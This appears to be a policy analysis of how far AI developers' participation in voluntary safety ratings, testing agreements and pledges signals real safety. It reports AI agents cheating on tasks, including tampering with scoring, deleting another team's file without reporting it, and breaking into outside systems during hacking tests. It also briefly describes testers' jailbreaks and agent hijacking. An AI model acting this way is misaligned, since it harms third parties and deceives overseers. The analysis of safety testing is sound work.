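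The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% (the paper also gives it as 22.9%) and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some hardly develop models of their own, and others may not want to reveal their defences to potential thieves. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, partly because those that make no such models automatically got full marks.

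Companies that signed early scored higher:

| When the company signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect, with the most careful companies signing first. But six of the seven early signatories are large or well-funded developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Those six averaged 74%, while the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. The early signatories' advantage may have more to do with their resources than with their eagerness to sign, though one company is too little evidence to be sure.

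The scoring also gives some credit for participation itself. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through their 2024 testing agreements. This is only one point in 30, but using it as evidence that developers with testing agreements behave better would be circular.

A more serious limitation is that every company in the data had signed, so we can't tell whether signatories are safer than other developers. We also can't tell whether signing changed what the companies did, because no one scored them before they signed. The scores measure how well signatories documented that they had kept their promises.

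A good record of this kind may not last. Google had the third-highest score, 77%, based on evidence up to December 2024. It had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that year, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

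In March 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter. They also complained that Google had refused to confirm whether AISI had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

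The complaint and the reply can both be true, because AISI received the model only after its release, which Google's statement didn't mention. A simple list of developers that let AISI test their models would also omit this timing. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish the exact dates of outside tests.

The case shows only that Google was late to publish its report and to give AISI access, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Other signatories also disclosed less than critics expected. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which the company said was "not a frontier model".

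### How much do ratings reward disclosure?

Transparency indexes do include companies that declined to cooperate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information, from the sources of their training data to how they enforce their rules for users. Seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14 the year before. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources.

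| Wrote its own report | Score | Did not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Anthropic | 46 |
| Writer | 72 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
| Google | 41 | Mistral | 18 |
| Amazon | 39 | Midjourney | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | xAI | 14 |
| Meta | 31 | | |
| **Average** | **54** | **Average** | **25** |

Much of this gap probably comes from the reports themselves. A company can reveal facts in its own report that outsiders could never have found, such as how it organises its staff. For 59% of the items about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that had written their own reports scored.

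Wan and colleagues also looked at six items on which a company can score only by making something public, such as by letting anyone download its model's weights, so writing a report shouldn't help. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. This suggests that the companies that cooperated were also somewhat more open in general, which is a selection effect. The evidence is weak because all 13 companies scored on two of the six items, so the whole difference comes from the other four.

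Anthropic wrote no report but scored higher than four of the seven companies that did. It also discussed its draft scores with the researchers at length, so calling it a non-participant is a little misleading.

New disclosures can make an industry look better even if no company has changed its conduct. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of security for model weights at only 5 of 16 companies. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 described how they prevent theft, and attributed the better result to new disclosures that companies had made for the index. Some of those defences may have existed before the companies disclosed them.

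The index measures transparency, not safety. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about a model's data and risks before they build products on it. IBM's score of 95 shows that it is unusually open about this information, but the index didn't test whether IBM's models are hard to misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety more directly. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and the institute's survey, which five of the companies answered. The table compares their overall scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. On the scoring scale, 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

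| Company | Score, December 2025 | Answered survey? | Score, July 2026 | Answered survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | Yes | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | Yes | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Yes | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | No | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | Yes | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | No | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | Yes | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | No | 0.47 | No |
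| Mistral | Not rated | – | 0.33 | No |

In July, the companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, a C-minus, and the others 0.58, an F. Some of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators and four more cover other voluntary pledges and reports. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little.

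Meta rose from sixth place to fourth when it started answering the survey, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh when it stopped, but answering may not have caused either change. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the two companies that had been just above it, xAI and Z.ai, both fell below that level. xAI's score dropped by 0.52, but the score of DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, dropped by 0.55, so xAI might have fallen just as far if it had answered.

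Meta's score rose by 0.22, and its survey answers may have helped. Its grade for information sharing went up from D-minus to D-plus. Its governance grade also improved, and it was one of two companies credited in the same edition with giving details of their whistleblowing arrangements through the survey or related documents. But Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, which doesn't depend on the survey.

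Meta's grade for current harms fell from D-plus to D-minus. This area covers safety benchmarks and known incidents, so it reflects conduct more directly than the other areas do. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that Meta behaved worse, because the July edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and two experts had left the panel and one had joined.

Rewards for disclosure probably don't explain the whole gap between companies that answered the survey and companies that didn't. If they did, the gap should be much smaller for current harms, where survey answers affect the grades less. Converted to numbers, the July grades for current harms average about 1.8 for companies that answered and 0.6 for the others, almost the same gap as in the overall scores.

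Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for much of that gap, however. Without them, the average for companies that answered falls to about 1.2. The closest comparison is between two Chinese companies, Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Their overall scores were 0.88 and 0.87, and both got a C-minus for current harms. The Future of Life Institute thinks both companies' ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation. If so, their decisions about the survey are little evidence of how safely they behave.

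Answering can also expose a weakness. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. The testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which the reviewers treated as a gap in OpenAI's safety practices. A company that did the same but stayed silent would have avoided that criticism, though the people grading an index still have to decide how to score a missing answer.

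### What do tests that need no consent show?

In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests it runs itself, without relying on what developers report. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and says it publishes every result.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one scenario, an agent had to free up shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

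The table shows results for six of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report in Ukrainian.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Developer's first US testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | August 2024 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | August 2024 |
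| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | May 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | May 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% | May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | May 2026 |

All four developers have testing agreements with CAISI, so an observer who knew only that could not have known which of these models cheat. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, none of which was among the five companies with agreements in May, were also among the worst. But the two models that cheated most, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, came from developers with agreements.

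Google's three models also differ greatly, with Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Because an agreement covers a company but the risk depends on the particular model, even a sincere signatory could have one model that behaves well and another that cheats.

When a developer signed its agreement is a better guide to how safely it behaves than whether it signed one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed in 2024, made the seven models that cheated least. They also did best in July 2026, when the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get past four models' safeguards and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed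 for under $300.

Neither test gives marks for answering questions, so rewards for disclosure can't explain these results. OpenAI and Anthropic may have signed first because they were already more careful, or they may have learned from almost two more years of testing. Their lead could also have another cause unrelated to the agreements.

The AISI cheating tests from July that Constantin reported covered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan's tests differ from AISI's, so the percentages aren't comparable, but Gray Swan's results suggest that several competitors would have looked worse if AISI had tested them too.

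Still, a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't make a developer safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July while looking for the answers to a hacking test, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project the same month. Gray Swan may not be fully independent of the industry, since its changelog for 2 December mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark.

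### Selection or improvement?

Ideally, researchers would test whether participation makes developers safer by measuring the same developers before and after they join. The transparency index comes close with a comparison of companies that had and hadn't signed a code of practice, which is a voluntary way to comply with the European Union's binding AI Act. Those that had signed, including xAI, which accepted only part of the code, scored 11 points higher on average.

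The code came out while Wan and colleagues were collecting and scoring the information, and they believe it hadn't yet affected how much companies disclosed. If so, the difference existed before anyone signed and would be a selection effect. But it depends heavily on IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, signatories would have been only about 4 points ahead. Mistral, which signed the whole code, scored 18.

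The evidence is clearer that being rated changes what companies disclose. After the researchers sent out draft scores for the 2025 index, companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 items each, and scores rose by about 10 points. This improved what the public knows, although it may not have made any model safer.

Improvements in disclosure don't always last. OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI's disclosure score fell from 49 to 35 and Meta's from 60 to 31. The drops were partly due to changes in the scored items, since 55 of the 100 items in 2025 were new and some of the others were stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. For example, OpenAI named the company that provided its computing power in its 2024 report but not in its 2025 one.

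The same has happened with safety promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. All four answered the 2026 survey. Taking part in a rating evidently doesn't prevent a company from weakening its commitments, though we can't know whether these companies would have weakened theirs further without the scrutiny.

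There is less public evidence about government testing, the kind most likely to make a model safer, because CAISI publishes so little. Google and SpaceXAI could provide a useful comparison because they signed agreements much later than OpenAI and Anthropic. If testing improves models, Google's and SpaceXAI's results on tests like Gray Swan's should begin to catch up. Google's Gemini 4 models already cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but this may only be because newer models cheat less or because Google built them for different purposes.

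Size and money complicate all these comparisons. A large developer can more easily afford a safety team, outside testers and staff to fill in questionnaires, so it may be safer and more likely to take part even if it cares no more about safety than a small one. Among the companies that declined to take part in the transparency index, one said its team was too busy to prepare a report, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

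But resources can't be the whole explanation. Google and SpaceXAI have ample resources, yet their models produced the two worst results in Gray Swan's cheating test. To learn more from participation than they could guess from a company's size, observers should compare developers with similar resources, though this leaves very few companies in each group.

Developers are also hard to divide into those that take part and those that don't, because a company often joins one programme but not another.

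| Developer | US testing agreement by May 2026 | Wrote a 2025 transparency report | Answered safety survey, December 2025 | Answered safety survey, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | No | Yes | Yes |
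| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

CAISI announced its agreement with xAI on 5 May 2026, about two weeks after the Future of Life Institute sent out the survey that xAI didn't answer. Microsoft accepted government testing but had declined to take part in the transparency index, while Meta took part in the index but not in government testing. The Chinese companies may have had no opportunity to sign an American agreement.

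If one quality, such as care about safety, decided whether developers took part, the same companies should join nearly everything. Only OpenAI and Google did so here. In Gray Swan's test, an OpenAI model cheated least and a Google model cheated most.

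## How much of participation is marketing or a response to pressure?

Developers may join different programmes for different benefits. Taking part can improve a developer's reputation, help it win government contracts, give it influence over future rules, provide useful technical advice and weaken the case for legislation. The earlier worked example treated these as a single benefit, equally valuable to safe and unsafe developers. But some should appeal more to careful developers, and at least one should appeal more to careless ones.

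A company that lets outsiders test its models can tell customers about it and may find it easier to hire researchers who worry about safety. The company is also harder to blame if something goes wrong. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's briefing, warns that developers that decline testing could face criticism if a released model later harms national security. They could also be sued. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has told prospective investors to expect "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A record of outside testing might help a company argue that it took reasonable care, but if the company ignored a bad finding, the record would help the plaintiffs.

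Government contracts could matter more in future. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes national rules for AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts a "procurement gate" among the proposal's most important requirements. This would presumably make government contracts depend on following the rules, so even a company with no interest in safety would have a reason to comply.

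Developers that work with officials can also influence what those officials consider practical. In September 2026, the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* asked what the two companies had to gain from warning about their own products, and its headline pointed to their wish to shape how AI is controlled. But a company that sincerely thinks AI is dangerous would also want to shape the rules.

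Technical advice is most useful to developers that intend to act on it, so it should attract careful companies. The prospect of avoiding a law should attract less careful ones, because a strict law would force them to change the most. In the earlier example, only safe developers joined when the benefit was 40. If avoiding a law were worth another 30 to unsafe developers alone, they would join too.

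### Doing just enough to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can prevent a law by improving their own conduct. In the model, companies first decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government sets a standard.

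In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose that a law would raise safety from 0 to 80, that each point is worth 1 to the public, and that campaigning for the law costs the public 30. If companies do nothing, campaigning leaves the public 50 better off, so it campaigns. If companies raise safety to 50 themselves, the law would add only 30 points, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign.

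The companies then avoid providing the last 30 points of safety and the expense of lobbying. The public is no worse off, since 50 points for free are worth as much to it as 80 points at a cost of 30. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation benefits some people and harms nobody, once lobbying costs are included.

How much the companies do depends on the threat they face. If a scandal cut the cost of a campaign to 10, they would have to raise safety to 70. If a campaign cost 80 or more, they would do nothing. An observer who saw safety rise from 50 to 70 might think the companies had become more responsible, when only the public mood had changed.

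Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on American data about toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their emissions more. Members may also put pressure on companies as customers and neighbours, so fear of new laws may not be the only reason for the cuts.

The public does well in this model because it can see what the companies have done. If companies instead made a promise that people believed was worth 50 points of safety but that delivered only 10, nobody would campaign, and the public would be left with 10. This is a serious worry for AI, where outsiders can rarely check whether a company's internal controls work.

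The simplified example also treats the industry as a single company. With several companies, each benefits from the absence of a law whether or not it helped to prevent one, so each would rather leave that work to the others. An accident at one company can revive demands for a law that would bind them all. Companies that have made commitments therefore have a selfish reason to want their rivals to make them too.

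### Meta and the American testing agreement

Meta used to publish the weights of its main models, the Llama series. In April 2026 it released a flagship model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private. When three rivals signed testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May, Meta became the only major American developer without one. Meta had also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice.

The New York Times reported on 23 June that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as summarised in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). The pressure came in emails, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). Quartz reported that Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said the company was still working through the details but "we hope to sign the agreement soon".

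Nobody reported a threat to punish Meta, but the government had just shown that it could act forcefully by ordering Anthropic, in the same month, to keep foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. Anthropic found the order so impractical that it switched the models off worldwide. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think-tank, argues that the order turned the administration's testing framework into a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. However, Anthropic had been under a testing agreement since 2024, so Meta could also have concluded that signing one offers little protection.

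Meta's delay in June was only weak evidence of reluctance. Its rivals had signed seven weeks earlier, and Meta had only begun selling a closed flagship model in April. A government that wants to see a model before anyone else has less to ask of a company that publishes its weights. According to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the administration later told developers that its testing framework would not cover open-weight models.

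Events in August made it less likely that Meta objected to outside testing itself. On 4 August it joined the White House talks about the framework. The next day it disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test. Irregular, an independent company that tests models for Meta, had accidentally given the model access to the internet. Since Meta already used an outside tester, its hesitation may have been about the government or the terms of the agreement. The Next Web suggests that a company spending so heavily on AI might not want to give anyone an early look at its newest designs.

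The incident brought more pressure. In a letter to Meta that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) welcomed the company's disclosure but warned about the risks of using unreleased models inside a company.

By early December, neither Meta nor CAISI appeared to have announced an agreement, more than five months after Meta said it hoped to sign soon. The negotiations may have stalled, or both sides may have lost interest once the White House had its own framework. Meta may also have signed without saying so, which would count against the idea that it wanted publicity, though it could still have been responding to pressure.

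If Meta does announce an agreement, its signature would be weak evidence that it is careful. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that without pressure 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones would sign. A signature then raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 73%. If pressure increases those shares to 98% and 90%, a signature raises the probability to only 52%. The terms would be more revealing, particularly whether Meta hands over versions without safeguards and how long before release it does so. It would also be useful to know whether Meta keeps submitting its best models after officials stop emailing.

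### What did the September accord commit companies to?

Meta signed the White House accord much more readily than the testing agreement, perhaps because Meta's chief executive had drafted the accord. Duball calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The accord is one page long. Besides the internal controls, outside assessments and board committee mentioned earlier, it asks each company to have an internal team check that the controls work, according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The controls should apply during both training and use, and cover areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.

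Trump called this "morally binding" document "almost like a constitution", but it came with no penalties. Some of the deadlines the companies set two months later are not firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's statement that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 but only "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

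The accord's origins fit quite well with the theory that developers volunteer to avoid a law. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to a proposed national AI regulator in a phone call with Trump, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The regulator would have resembled FINRA, the industry-run body that supervises American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg argued that its appointees should share the president's preference for light regulation, but he didn't ask Trump to drop the plan.

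A few weeks later, Zuckerberg discussed the subject with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and then with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, while Huang gathered support. The account comes from anonymous sources, but Semafor and Politico each confirmed it with several people.

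The companies had reason to fear a stricter law. A July draft of *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) defined "critical safety incidents" to include a developer losing control of a model and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The hacking incidents then drew more attention to such bills. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were also preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

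But the White House itself was never much of a threat. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Constantin (2026) observed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that every binding review proposed in Washington had become voluntary. The administration may have wanted the accord as much as the companies did, since it faced criticism over AI safety and a backlash against data centres shortly before the midterm elections.

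Some signatories have also asked for more regulation. OpenAI's blueprint states that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. A company that wanted no law would have little reason to publish that, but one that expected a law anyway might want to help write it. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start".

### Why does a widely signed promise reveal so little?

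Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been the industry's most vocal advocate for slowing down AI development, according to Duball. He and Zuckerberg, who had objected to the proposed regulator a month earlier, agreed to the same document. The companies' signatures alone did not show how differently their leaders viewed the risks.

The number of signatories also limits how much an observer can learn from a signature. Six companies signed, while Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch but didn't sign. Suppose that half of these eight companies are careful. At least two of the six signatories must then be careless, so the probability that a given signatory is careful is at most 67%. If all eight had signed, it would have been 50%, the same as before anyone signed. It could have reached 100% only if four or fewer had signed.

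These are upper limits, and the real figures are probably lower because there is little sign that the companies that stayed out were the careless ones. Microsoft had already agreed to let CAISI test its unreleased models, which requires much more of a company than the accord does.

Further pledges from the same companies add little evidence, because a careless company that would sign one pledge for publicity would probably sign another. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft signed them too.

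### Do motives matter if testing finds faults?

If testers find a dangerous fault and the company fixes it, users are safer, including when the company submitted the model only to please the White House. Pressure may even make testing more useful by bringing in unsafe developers. With the probabilities in the earlier example, testing ten models from unsafe developers would turn up six damaging findings on average, compared with one for ten models from safe developers. A programme can therefore find more faults while membership becomes less informative.

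Government testing has led to security fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and its attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

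AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some of these reports led OpenAI to change its product, how it enforced its rules or how it trained its automated monitors.

Anthropic made larger changes after similar tests. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a "universal jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests. The testers disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

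Both accounts come from the companies, which could choose what findings to describe. Neither account includes the share of reported faults the companies fixed, or the number they would have found on their own. But the ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence that government testers can add something, because OpenAI's engineers had seen the flaws and misjudged them.

Motives still affect how much good testing does. A company that takes part only because of pressure may withhold its riskiest model, ignore the findings or stop when the pressure ends. It may also hand over a model late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever its reasons. If the company's participation helps prevent a law that would have required more thorough testing, the faults testers find have to be weighed against those the law would have exposed.

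So the fixes are a good argument for persuading reluctant developers to take part, but they don't justify concluding that a developer is safe because it agreed.

### Which costly acts brought little publicity?

OpenAI and Anthropic have done a fair amount of expensive work that few people would hear about, which developers would be expected to avoid if they took part only for publicity. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, along with versions of its models that would answer harmful requests. After the July hacking incidents, Anthropic let AISI's researchers study its model's private reasoning, although this was likely to produce more bad headlines. The companies later wrote about much of this work, but few customers are likely to choose a chatbot because of it.

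The secret White House framework gives companies even less publicity. A company can announce that it took part, but customers can't find out what its model had to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get a model early. Judging by the government's messages to AI labs, some labs took part anyway.

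Cooperation that the public doesn't know about is evidence against a desire for publicity, but not against pressure. Officials still know which companies cooperate, and they can award contracts or restrict a model's sale. To rule out both motives, an observer would need to know what a company does when neither the public nor the government is watching.

Such evidence usually emerges only through leaks, lawsuits or accidents. The New York Times' report on the months before the Hugging Face break-in is one example. According to Duball's summary of emails that the newspaper saw, OpenAI's executives called for faster testing of models, and the company did not carry out adequate security checks. This is one newspaper's account of one company, and OpenAI's models have since done well in tests that it didn't control. But OpenAI had joined almost every voluntary programme open to it, and its participation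 had not shown outsiders how it was treating warnings from its staff.

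## How should evaluators treat developers that stay out?

Absence can be as hard to interpret as participation, because a developer may stay out for reasons unrelated to its models. The table lists the main reasons, what each implies, and what evidence for it an observer could look for.

| Reason for staying out | What it implies about safety | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the result | Bad news | The developer has run similar tests itself and won't discuss them |
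| Cost | Little, if the developer is small | It answers short questionnaires but declines expensive tests |
| Legal risk | Little, unless the risk comes from its own conduct | It names the terms it objects to and accepts the rest |
| Trade secrets | Little | It accepts testing under stricter confidentiality |
| No invitation | Nothing | The evaluator confirms it |
| Distrust of the evaluator | Little | It submits to another evaluator that is just as strict |
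| A government's request | Nothing | Officials confirm it, and the developer returns when the request ends |

Few developers will admit that they fear the result, and any of the other reasons for staying out can serve as an excuse. But if the stated reason is true, the developer's other behaviour should fit it. For example, Meta's delay in signing with CAISI looked less like fear of testing once outsiders learned that Meta already used a private tester, Irregular.

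### How much is an absence worth?

Suppose there are 100 developers, half of them safe. An evaluator invites 60 at random. Of those it invites, 90% of the safe developers and 50% of the unsafe ones join.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited and joined | 27 | 15 | 64% |
| Invited and refused | 3 | 15 | 17% |
| Never invited | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All absent developers | 23 | 35 | 40% |

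A refusal is strong evidence here that a developer is unsafe, since unsafe developers are five times as likely to refuse as safe ones. But if observers can't tell who was invited, they have to assign all 58 absent developers the same 40% chance of being safe. That raises the reputation of the 18 that refused from 17% to 40% and lowers the reputation of the 40 that were never invited from 50% to 40%.

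The 40% also depends on the evaluator inviting developers at random. If the evaluator mostly invited those with a good reputation, and only 30% of the others were safe, an absent developer would have a 29% chance of being safe.

### When a government asks developers to wait

The clearest case of a developer staying out for innocent reasons came in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An administration official explained that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

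*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) appeared two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit for testing. "Declined" is a strong word if the company was doing what its government had asked. Careful and careless developers would probably both have complied with such a request, so complying should not have changed an observer's opinion of either company.

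Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld from AISI earlier that month, is harder to judge. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests that the request covered it too, and Stan reports that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the White House so far. But OpenAI let AISI test Astra in the same week, which doesn't fit a policy covering every model unless American officials had already finished with Astra.

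An observer can allow for this doubt. Suppose Anthropic's earlier participation had raised the probability that it was safe to 64%, as in the example. If Anthropic then withheld a model from testing without an excuse, that probability would fall to 26%. If there was an even chance that the government's request explained the absence, the probability would fall only to 57%. These figures treat the two decisions as separate pieces of evidence, which overstates their combined weight, since the same managers probably made both.

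The Telegraph reported on 11 October, according to the Straits Times, that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. If either company withholds a model from the institute now, observers have more reason to ask why.

### When a developer objects to the terms

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act and show in another way that it does.

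Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also mentioned a letter from more than 40 large European companies asking the EU to pause the Act. The same month, xAI agreed to sign only the safety chapter. It complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter overreached.

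xAI's partial signature tells an observer more than Meta's refusal does. A developer that rejects the copyright rules and accepts the safety rules has shown that safety rules weren't its main objection. Meta could also have signed the safety chapter alone. Since it didn't, either it objected to that chapter as well or it objected to the whole idea of the code. Neither would prove that its models were dangerous. Authors were suing Meta over its training data at the time, so it had reason to be wary of new promises about copyright, whatever the state of its safety work.

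But xAI's choice was only a promise about safety, which doesn't guarantee a safe model. Grok 4.7, from xAI's successor, later cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers that don't sign may get more requests for information, because officials will know less about how they comply. This seems a sensible way to treat developers that stay out, because it puts some pressure on them without announcing a conclusion that nobody has evidence for.

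### When nobody asked

Smaller American developers have complained that they had no real chance to take part in the White House's testing framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing in August. A person familiar with it told her that officials hadn't clearly defined which models were "state-of-the-art" or which posed a national-security risk, although the framework apparently applies only to models that meet both criteria.

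Companies that publish their models' weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Customers who did so would be wrongly grouping developers that officials never invited with developers that refused.

The framework may also burden developers that can join. Nolan cites an Axios report that submitted models would stay in high-security environments and that a developer's own employees would have limited access to them. A company with several strong models could work on another during the wait of up to 30 days, but a company with only one might have to stop work, so its refusal would be weaker evidence of a problem.

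### How Leapfrog graded hospitals that skipped its survey

An evaluator that publishes ratings has to decide what rating, if any, to give a developer that stays out, even when there are several possible explanations for its absence. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that rates hospitals, is now in court over how it treats hospitals that don't participate.

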